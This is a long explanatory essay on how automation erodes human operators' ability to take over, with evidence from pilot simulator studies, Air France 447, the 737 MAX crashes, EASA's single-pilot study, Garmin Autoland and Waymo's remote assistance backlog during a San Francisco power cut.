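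Anyone who wants to remove the crew would still have to show that the automation is safe enough without them. By the rule of three, showing that it would lose an aircraft less than once in 10 million flights would take 30 million flights without a loss, roughly nine months of flying by every airline in the world. Flights with pilots on board are poor evidence because whenever a pilot steps in, nobody sees what the automation would have done. An airline could run the new software on ordinary flights without connecting it to the controls, and compare its decisions with the crew's. The airline would learn a lot about common problems but, as with driving models compared with recordings, it couldn't see what would have happened if the software's decisions had been carried out.

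Designers who make automation more reliable cannot assume that crews will still recover from the same share of its failures. As automation fails less often, crews get less practice at taking over, and the remaining failures may be the ones that people also find hardest to handle.

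## Why people who rarely intervene become worse at intervening

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can make people less able to back it up, mainly in chemical plants and similar industries. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But they lose the practice of running the plant by hand, which kept them skilled and aware of what the plant was doing. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

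In the previous section's invented example, crews saved 99 of the 100 flights that the automation couldn't handle. Suppose better automation reduces those 100 cases to 10, but crews with less practice save only 9 of them. One flight still crashes, so the better automation has prevented no accidents.

Airlines' fatal accident rate has fallen several-fold since Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, while cockpits have become far more automated. Better engines, warning systems and training also contributed, but any harm from lost skill has clearly been smaller than the combined safety gains. This record is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which was about how well people handle the failures that remain.

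A person who takes over may be out of practice, may not have been paying attention, may not know what state the system is in, or may be too startled to think clearly. These problems need different remedies. A simulator session can restore a pilot's skills, for example, but it won't keep the pilot alert in the sixth hour of a night flight.

### Loss of practice

Bainbridge noted that experienced operators move a process to a new operating level with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner again. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy handling.

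In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls, turned off.

The pilots had retained their handling skills well. On arrivals without either aid, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven. With the autopilot on, they missed the speed in four of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

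The pilots did worse at the mental side of flying. The researchers took away the computer that normally follows the route, so they had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
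| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Most pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they got into trouble because they didn't keep checking where they were and what came next. Only one completed the whole exercise without such an error.

The study has no comparison group of pilots who navigate by beacon every day, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. An earlier experiment, in 1971, measured the loss directly by training pilots, keeping them from flying for four months and testing them again. The pilots kept most of their handling skill but forgot much of the procedures.

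Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues had practised flying on basic instruments extensively in their early training. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for handling skills may not hold for pilots who get less of this practice in training.

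### Loss of attention

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key when it did. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. Their performance then levelled off.

Mackworth's observers still caught about three-quarters of the signals after two hours. Bainbridge cited his work when she wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, which is a little too strong. But his observers knew that a signal would come every few minutes, while a pilot watching a reliable autopilot may wait years for a serious failure.

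Giving people a task while they monitor may not keep them attentive. Some plants required operators to write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can record numbers without registering them. She concluded that automatic alarms should replace human monitoring. But it is then unclear who will notice when an alarm stops working, and alarms that are usually false cause the problems described earlier.

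Casner and colleagues also measured attention by asking the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 percent when they steered by the flight director, and 7 percent with neither. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56.

Daydreaming during automated flight may have let the pilots' navigation skills fade. Or pilots who navigate well may find following the route more interesting, and so daydream less. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

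### Losing track of the system's state

An operator can be skilled and alert and still lack the information needed to act. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot may hold the aircraft level by moving the controls further and further to one side. The pilot sees steady flight until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, and then has to control an aircraft that is already close to rolling over. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail in an obvious way.

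Researchers have studied this handover most thoroughly in cars. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and others combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels about 80 metres in that time. The experiments' averages ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

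The last of these findings suggests that experiments overestimate how well drivers would take over on the road, where a driver's first takeover in months may be the critical one. A quick response may also be a poor one. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers who had been looking away needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In that time, a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre.

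### Startle and surprise

In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had all trained for, such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded quickly and with little variation when an emergency happened as it does in training, but their responses were slower and varied widely when it came without warning in a different setting. The pilots had just shown that they knew the procedures, so loss of practice can't explain the difference.

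Psychologists distinguish between startle, a physical stress reaction to something sudden and threatening, and surprise, which occurs when events differ from what a person expected. Either can happen without the other, as when a loud bang startles a pilot who knows what caused it, or a display quietly goes blank and surprises a pilot without alarming them.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator, including a lightning strike, an engine failure and cargo that broke loose. While flying, they listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point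 scale of startle, after adjusting for differences between pilots and scenarios. The researchers found no detectable separate effect of surprise.

Startle slowed pilots much less than dealing with an emergency did. With startle and surprise held equal, pilots responded 257 milliseconds more slowly during the engine failure than during a normal take-off, presumably because they were busy keeping the aircraft straight. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but it slowed them only briefly. More experienced pilots slowed less overall.

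Other results on startle are mixed. In a 2025 laboratory experiment, startled people did no worse on a single task, and slightly better when it was difficult. People in a simulator know their lives are not at risk, so these experiments may underestimate how much startle affects pilots in a real emergency.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its speed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The French investigation agency, the BEA, traced the accident that followed in its *Final Report* (2012).

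The main speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The procedure for unreliable speed is to hold a known nose angle and thrust, which keeps an aircraft flying safely without any speed reading, but neither co-pilot connected the situation with that procedure. The one flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. The other told him several times to descend, and he partly did.

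About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. Instead, the co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick, which raises the nose. When the captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

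The stall warning's design made the situation harder to understand. Once the measured speed dropped very low, the computers rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the stall had worsened. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Several of the mechanisms described above contributed. BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained for unreliable speed readings or manual flying at high altitude, and concluded that startle played a major part in the first seconds. The co-pilots also had to work out the aircraft's state from a series of fault messages. Inattention is a less convincing explanation, because they had been discussing the weather ahead and had changed course a few minutes earlier, probably to avoid it.

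BEA examined 13 earlier cases of the same failure, in which an A330 or the related A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All of those crews kept control, though few followed the procedure exactly. Thirteen recoveries and one crash don't suggest that automation had left pilots in general unable to fly.

The 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment faced a similar failure. The researchers blocked the speed probes and disabled the system that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, though only five added thrust. Half then sorted out the problem after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Even very experienced pilots therefore often had trouble diagnosing the fault, but few held the nose up despite the warning.

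### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. A single false sensor reading could activate MCAS, and it would activate again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it.

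Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to deal with such a fault. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, use the electric trim switches to relieve the force, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. That procedure is for a runaway trim, when the tail moves when it shouldn't, and ends with switching off the electric motor. Flying magazine notes that Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' training because it expected them to recognise the fault as a familiar runaway trim.

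Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback for this failure and tested their response in a simulator. But its engineers reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the false sensor reading that would cause it. On a real flight, that reading would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger alerts that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing had never shown pilots the failure with these warnings.

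Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta, but they didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's teamwork.

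After that crash, Boeing reminded pilots about the switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them within minutes of take-off. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed. In 2022 Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but complained that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew managed the aircraft's speed.

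Lack of practice probably mattered less here than on Air France 447. The first crew to face the fault recovered from it, and the others faced alarms that pointed to several problems at once. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond, without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB called for better ways to check those assumptions, and The Daily Herald reported a suggestion that the tests include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

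### Training for unfamiliar failures

Airlines often train pilots on a predictable list of emergencies, so pilots may learn what to do when they know what is coming. Dutch researchers tested an alternative with 20 airline pilots, who spent half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. One group knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times. For the other group, the researchers mixed up the failures without saying which was next, and varied the wind, the timing and the affected side of the aircraft.

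All 20 pilots then faced a new combination, in which one engine lost power and the rudder became much less effective. At low speed, uneven thrust could roll the aircraft faster than the controls could correct, so a pilot had to land fast or with little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Of the other eight in that group, four lost control in the air. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur in only about one in 180 experiments.

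The pilots were tested on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The varied training also didn't make pilots better at handling surprises in general. Both groups took about equally long to identify a failure of the speed display, which neither had practised. The varied training seems to have taught pilots a principle about uneven thrust that they could apply in new circumstances. This fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, since operators can't practise for a fault nobody has foreseen.

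*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures, design and automation usually aim to reduce variation in how people work, although these measures would seldom succeed if people couldn't adapt. The Qantas 32 crew adapted well when they departed from procedure and declined to pump fuel through a damaged wing. But the Air France co-pilot also departed from procedure, so airlines need pilots who can judge when to do so.

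### Practice, displays and active work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Many airlines allow something similar. Eleven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but most left the flight director on, so they practised following its instructions rather than working out the control movements from the instruments. The researchers recommend some practice with both switched off, and separate practice in navigation and diagnosis, the skills they found to be weaker.

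Their evidence for this is indirect. Pilots who reported more recent practice didn't fly measurably better in the experiment, and those who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The numbers were small, and the airlines' exercises may have covered only a few familiar faults.

Displays can help people keep track of what the automation is doing and how close it is to its limits. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Tove Helldin and colleagues continuously showed some drivers the car's estimated ability to keep driving itself in snow. These drivers took over faster when they needed to, and spent more time looking away from the road. Such a display is useful as long as the car can detect when it is nearing its limits, but drivers who rely on it may be less prepared for a failure the car doesn't detect. After the Air France accident, BEA recommended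 that regulators consider requiring a direct display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the stall even when the warning was silent.

Another approach is to leave people some of the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that people who had used a computer's advice to make decisions recovered faster when the computer failed than people who had watched it make all the decisions. But Bainbridge described an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's answer as well.

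Some employers keep people alert by adding artificial events. Airport X-ray machines, for example, insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary luggage so screeners regularly have something to find. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the automation itself fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

None of these measures helps if the person has no time to act. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

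### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nominally overseeing an automated system can take the blame for an accident, even if they had little real control. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The crash of Air France 447 is one of her examples.

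In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking to avoid conflicts with its own system. The safety driver, the only person in the car, was supposed to intervene but was watching a television show on her phone.

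Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But anyone familiar with Mackworth's work could have predicted that a person alone in a car that nearly always drives itself would stop paying attention. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and the NTSB criticised the company for doing too little to supervise its drivers or counter this kind of complacency.

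Elish's point is a stronger argument for designing the overseer's job so that a person can do it than for removing the overseer, as some people suggest after cases like this. The overseer needs enough time to respond, clear information and regular practice. If Uber had removed the driver and changed nothing else, the car would still have hit Herzberg, while an attentive driver might well have saved her. A company could check whether people can do the job by introducing unannounced failures in a simulator or on a closed track and measuring how often ordinary operators correct them in time. If they rarely do, the company shouldn't count them as a safeguard or expect them to take the blame.

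## How authority is divided between people and automation in aircraft, cars and power plants

Three factors explain most of the differences in how designers divide authority between people and automation: how much time there is to act, whether the system can stop safely while it waits for help, and how many systems may need help at once. The time to act can differ greatly, since the safety driver in Tempe had a few seconds to brake, while the operators of a nuclear plant usually have at least half an hour before they need to do anything.

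| System | Time to act | Safe stopping state | Systems that may need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in cruise | 15 seconds after a sudden loss of cabin pressure, hours for some other faults | None before landing | One per crew, or several per operator on the ground |
| Driverless taxi | About a second before a collision, minutes if the car is only unsure | Usually a stop, though it may block traffic | Hundreds |
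| Nuclear reactor | About 30 minutes or more, by design | The chain reaction stops in seconds, but the fuel still needs cooling | Every reactor on a site |

Automation needs the authority to act alone when a person can't notice and understand a problem in time. A system that can stop safely can wait for a person to make a hard decision. How long it waits depends on how many other systems need decisions from the same people.

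### Proposals for smaller airline crews

European rules require two pilots on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Long flights often carry three or four so they can take turns sleeping. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would reduce the number of pilots on long flights. A more ambitious idea is single-pilot operations, in which one pilot would fly from take-off to landing with no other pilot on board.

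EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which finished in June 2025. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether flying with one pilot awake in the cruise could be as safe as flying with two (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

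*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment on emergencies, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each run one pilot left the cockpit, and then either a passenger became seriously ill or two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The remaining pilot had to deal with the problem and decide when to call the other back. For 15 minutes after the call, the returning pilot could read the displays and listen, but was not supposed to act or join in decisions, because someone who has just woken up may not think clearly.

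The pilots coped very differently. During the hydraulic failure, three of the nine pilots flying alone rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10, while one rated it close to zero. One pilot switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Another, dealing with the sick passenger, chose to divert to a closed airport and realised the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning colleague.

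After the hydraulic failure, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, although it still worked. They concluded that no nearby runway was long enough and chose London, about an hour further away, despite the aircraft's warning to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or deliberate caution.

### The five concerns

The researchers were most concerned that a lone pilot might become incapacitated. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. A camera can track how often a pilot blinks, but it may not work through sunglasses, and it can't ask a question and judge whether the answer makes sense. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as another pilot can. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes,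 but they might come too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Fatigue is a much more common problem. In the other experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. When two pilots are awake, they can talk to each other and notice if one stops responding.

The sleeping pilot isn't immediately useful as a backup either. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just returned from a rest, but the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would be harder, because it may leave people only 15 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up,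 understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their work. Software can check some predictable tasks, such as setting the flaps correctly for the speed, but the researchers found no general technical or procedural replacement for cross-checking. People who check their own decisions may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the mistake.

The last concern was that the lone pilot might have to leave for the toilet while the other pilot was still groggy, so nobody fit to fly would be at the controls. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits.

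### "Not demonstrated" and "shown to be unsafe"

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA said that it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with the current cockpit design and within the limits of the research. Neither statement means the researchers showed the arrangement to be more dangerous.

Niedermeier and Buch were looking for possible hazards and said they couldn't estimate how likely each one was. One of nine lone pilots chose a closed airport, which is compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from 0.3 to 48 percent. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so the A350 experiment doesn't show how often two pilots would have made the same mistakes. The resting pilots hadn't slept, and spent the time in a briefing room or at a coffee bar.

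Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of the new systems they planned to install, so the study is much better evidence about removing a pilot from today's cockpit than about the cockpit manufacturers eventually want to build. Still, a regulator can keep the present rule without proof of danger, because the companies proposing the change have to show that it is safe. If they want a new monitoring system to count as part of that case, they have to let someone test it.

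Pilots already fly alone for short periods, which supporters of smaller crews can cite as a precedent. European rules allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The proposal would extend this to between two and two and a half hours and might allow proper sleep outside the cockpit. The existing practice makes the idea less radical than it sounds, but a pilot left alone for longer is more likely to become bored or drowsy, or to need the toilet urgently.

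### Pilots, manufacturers and EASA's plan

Pilots' unions welcomed the finding. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* quotes Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association, who called the push for smaller crews commercially driven and said new technology should complement two pilots instead of replacing one. In a statement republished in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots accepted that the result was "not a final verdict".

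Unions benefit from keeping pilots' jobs and airlines from cutting them, so neither side's position is enough to establish whether the proposal is safe. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has said he would like one pilot to fly the airline's 737s. Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit from letting one pilot sleep unless regulators also allowed crews to work longer. Some pilots in the A350 experiment worried about such longer hours. If a flight relied on each pilot getting enough rest, waking a colleague could make the crew run out of legal working time before the destination, so a lone pilot might hesitate to call for help.

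Airbus has worked towards having a single pilot at the controls during cruise. According to *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the design aims the company presented in 2022 include detecting drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping the pilot manage failures, making the aircraft more resilient and allowing a safe toilet break, while preserving the pilot's responsibilities. These aims closely match the researchers' concerns, but Airbus had not explained in enough detail how it would achieve them.

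EASA decided to focus on developing and testing new cockpit technology with two pilots on board, and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial with two pilots. In *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, Dubois described the report as a change of position by the agency, but EASA said the result matched its expectations.

EASA's plan should produce good evidence on drowsiness and false alarms, which are common, but it will produce much less on sudden collapse. Suppose 100 aircraft with monitoring equipment each fly 4,000 hours a year with two pilots, which gives 800,000 pilot-hours. At one collapse per million pilot-hours, these aircraft would average less than one real case a year.

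### How reliable a lone pilot's backup would have to be

Aviation doctors have long used a "1 percent rule" to decide who is healthy enough to fly. An airline pilot's chance of sudden incapacitation should be no more than about 1 percent a year, which is roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that only a tenth of flying time is critical, mainly around take-off and landing, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one critical case in 100. The resulting rate of fatal accidents is

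10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Manufacturers use the same one-in-a-billion figure for a catastrophic failure. If there is no second pilot, the aircraft is in danger whenever the pilot collapses, in cruise as well as near the ground. Automation would have to save the aircraft in 999 of 1,000 such cases to reach the same figure.

That target is much easier to test than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers could support it with about 3,000 simulated collapses if the aircraft landed safely every time. The simulations would have to include bad weather, closed runways and the last seconds before touchdown.

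Subtle incapacitation, such as when a pilot is confused but still moving the controls, is harder for automation to handle than unconsciousness, because the automation has to determine whether to take authority away from someone who may be right. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, 2,000 times the rate assumed for sudden collapse. This figure is rough because people chose whether to answer and the survey didn't define the term, so many of the cases were probably tiredness.

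Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also cite American accident data from the 1980s. Pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. When a pilot was incapacitated on a scheduled airline flight, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because an accident database tends to miss flights on which a lone pilot recovered. The small single-pilot aircraft also had no automatic landing system.

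If an airliner must be able to land itself when its only pilot collapses at any point in the flight, it must be able to fly without a pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the pilot would then be useful for making decisions when something unforeseen happens. The rest of the time, the pilot would monitor the automation, which people do poorly after it has been reliable for years.

### Emergency automatic landing

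Some light aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in May 2020, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, flies the approach and lands. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it is available on more than 15 models. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA also approved emergency automatic landing on the PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, in September 2026.

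The only recorded use of Garmin's Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Daleo reports in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that, according to the operator, the system switched itself on when the cabin pressure became unsafe. The pilots put on oxygen masks and left Autoland running, and it landed the aircraft near Denver 36 minutes after take-off.

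The aircraft automatically radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, and Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* at first reported this as fact. Both pilots were actually conscious, and SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the operator as saying they were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. The landing therefore shows that Autoland can complete a real flight, but not what would have happened without anyone to correct it. Statistically, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, so most of the evidence still comes from Garmin's tests and the certification process.

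It made sense for the system to act first and let the pilots cancel it, because people who lose oxygen often don't realise that their judgement is failing. A false activation would have been a nuisance, but conscious pilots could have switched it off.

An emergency landing system also has to meet a lower standard than one that lands the aircraft every day. If nobody on board can fly, even a system that failed once in 100 landings would save nearly everyone. Airlines operate about 38.7 million flights a year, so the same failure rate on ordinary flights would destroy more than a thousand aircraft a day. A system's success in emergencies is therefore weak evidence that it could replace a pilot.

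### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a driverless taxi needs help, it can usually stop and request it from a person elsewhere. Waymo calls these people remote assistance agents. If a car meets a confusing set of traffic cones, for example, it can send an agent its camera images and a question about which lane is open. The agent answers the question or suggests a path but doesn't steer the car, and the car's software decides how to use the advice.

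In remote driving, a person controls the steering and brakes over a radio link. A half-second delay would matter a great deal at 50 kilometres an hour, because the car travels about 7 metres in that time. With remote assistance, the car still detects pedestrians itself and can brake without a person's approval. If the link fails, it can stay where it is.

The car may formally keep control while the agent makes the critical decision. Suppose a car's software queries the agent about whether a stopped school bus has its warning lights on, and the agent wrongly answers no. If the software accepts the answer, the car will drive past a bus that children may be leaving. Companies should count such an error as a failure of the whole service, even though no person was driving.

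One agent can serve many cars because most cars need no help at any given moment. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

### The San Francisco power cut

On the same day as the Colorado landing, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. In California, drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do this. But the cars sometimes sent requests to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

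During the power cut, people filmed Waymo cars standing at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day. A few days later, the company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. It also said that the power cut had caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and that the resulting backlog had delayed some answers and added to congestion. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, said that it was looking into what had happened.

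The cars were programmed with the rule for dark traffic signals, and a single car waiting for confirmation would have caused little disruption. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. It planned to give cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

A stopped car was also less safe than usual. A taxi that pauses at a junction for a minute normally delays only a few drivers, but during a power cut dozens of them can block streets that fire engines need. The safety of stopping therefore depends partly on how many cars stop at once.

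### Staffing for one request at a time

To understand the backlog, suppose a company has 1,200 cars in a city, and each needs an agent's help once an hour on average, for one minute each time. On average, 1,200/60, or 20, agents are busy.

If the requests are independent, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. With 35 agents on duty, the company would be short of staff less than 0.1 percent of the time. A manager would see almost no waiting in months of ordinary records and might conclude that 35 agents were more than enough.

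Suppose the power fails in a third of the city, where 400 of the cars are driving. After every three minutes of driving, each car reaches a dark signal and spends one minute getting confirmation from an agent. The company would need about 100 agents to answer these cars alone without delay. On an ordinary day, the same 400 cars keep about seven agents busy.

With only 35 agents, the company can answer 35 requests a minute, so each of the 400 cars gets an answer about once every 11.4 minutes. A car spends three of those minutes driving and one with an agent, so it waits more than seven minutes at every dark signal. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no other cars in the fleet request help.

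Cars with the same software send the same request when they meet the same condition, so their requests aren't independent. Assuming they are repeats the error of treating backup programs as independent when they fail on the same inputs. More months of data wouldn't correct the estimate unless they happened to include a large power cut.

Growth can make the problem worse. A fleet a hundred times larger would keep 2,000 agents busy on average, with a standard deviation of only 45. The company would need about 150 spare agents for the same protection against chance variation. That is 7.5 percent of the average, compared with 75 percent for the small fleet. Cutting the percentage margin would therefore seem safe, but a single software fault or communications failure could now affect a hundred times as many cars.

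Hiring enough agents for the worst day would be very expensive, so it is better to reduce the number of questions cars send them. One agent could confirm that the power is out in a district, and every car there could use the answer. The company could also stop sending cars into the district and have those already there park away from junctions. However, an error in a shared answer would affect every car that used it.

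Single-pilot airliners with help from the ground would face the same difficulty. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe an arrangement in which one ground operator watches several flights and gives a pilot full attention when needed. A line of thunderstorms or satellite jamming could leave many pilots needing that attention at once, but giving every flight its own operator would remove the saving from flying with one pilot. Because an aircraft can't stop and wait as a car can, each flight would have to be able to continue safely without a response from the ground.

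### The first half-hour at a nuclear plant

In a nuclear reactor, the automatic protection system has authority over the first response. If it measures a dangerous pressure, temperature or power level, it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. It also starts emergency cooling if needed. Operators can also trigger a shutdown, but the automatic shutdown doesn't depend on them.

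A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1 percent after an hour and about half a percent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away 24 tonnes of water an hour. Operators or automatic systems have to keep replacing that water for days.

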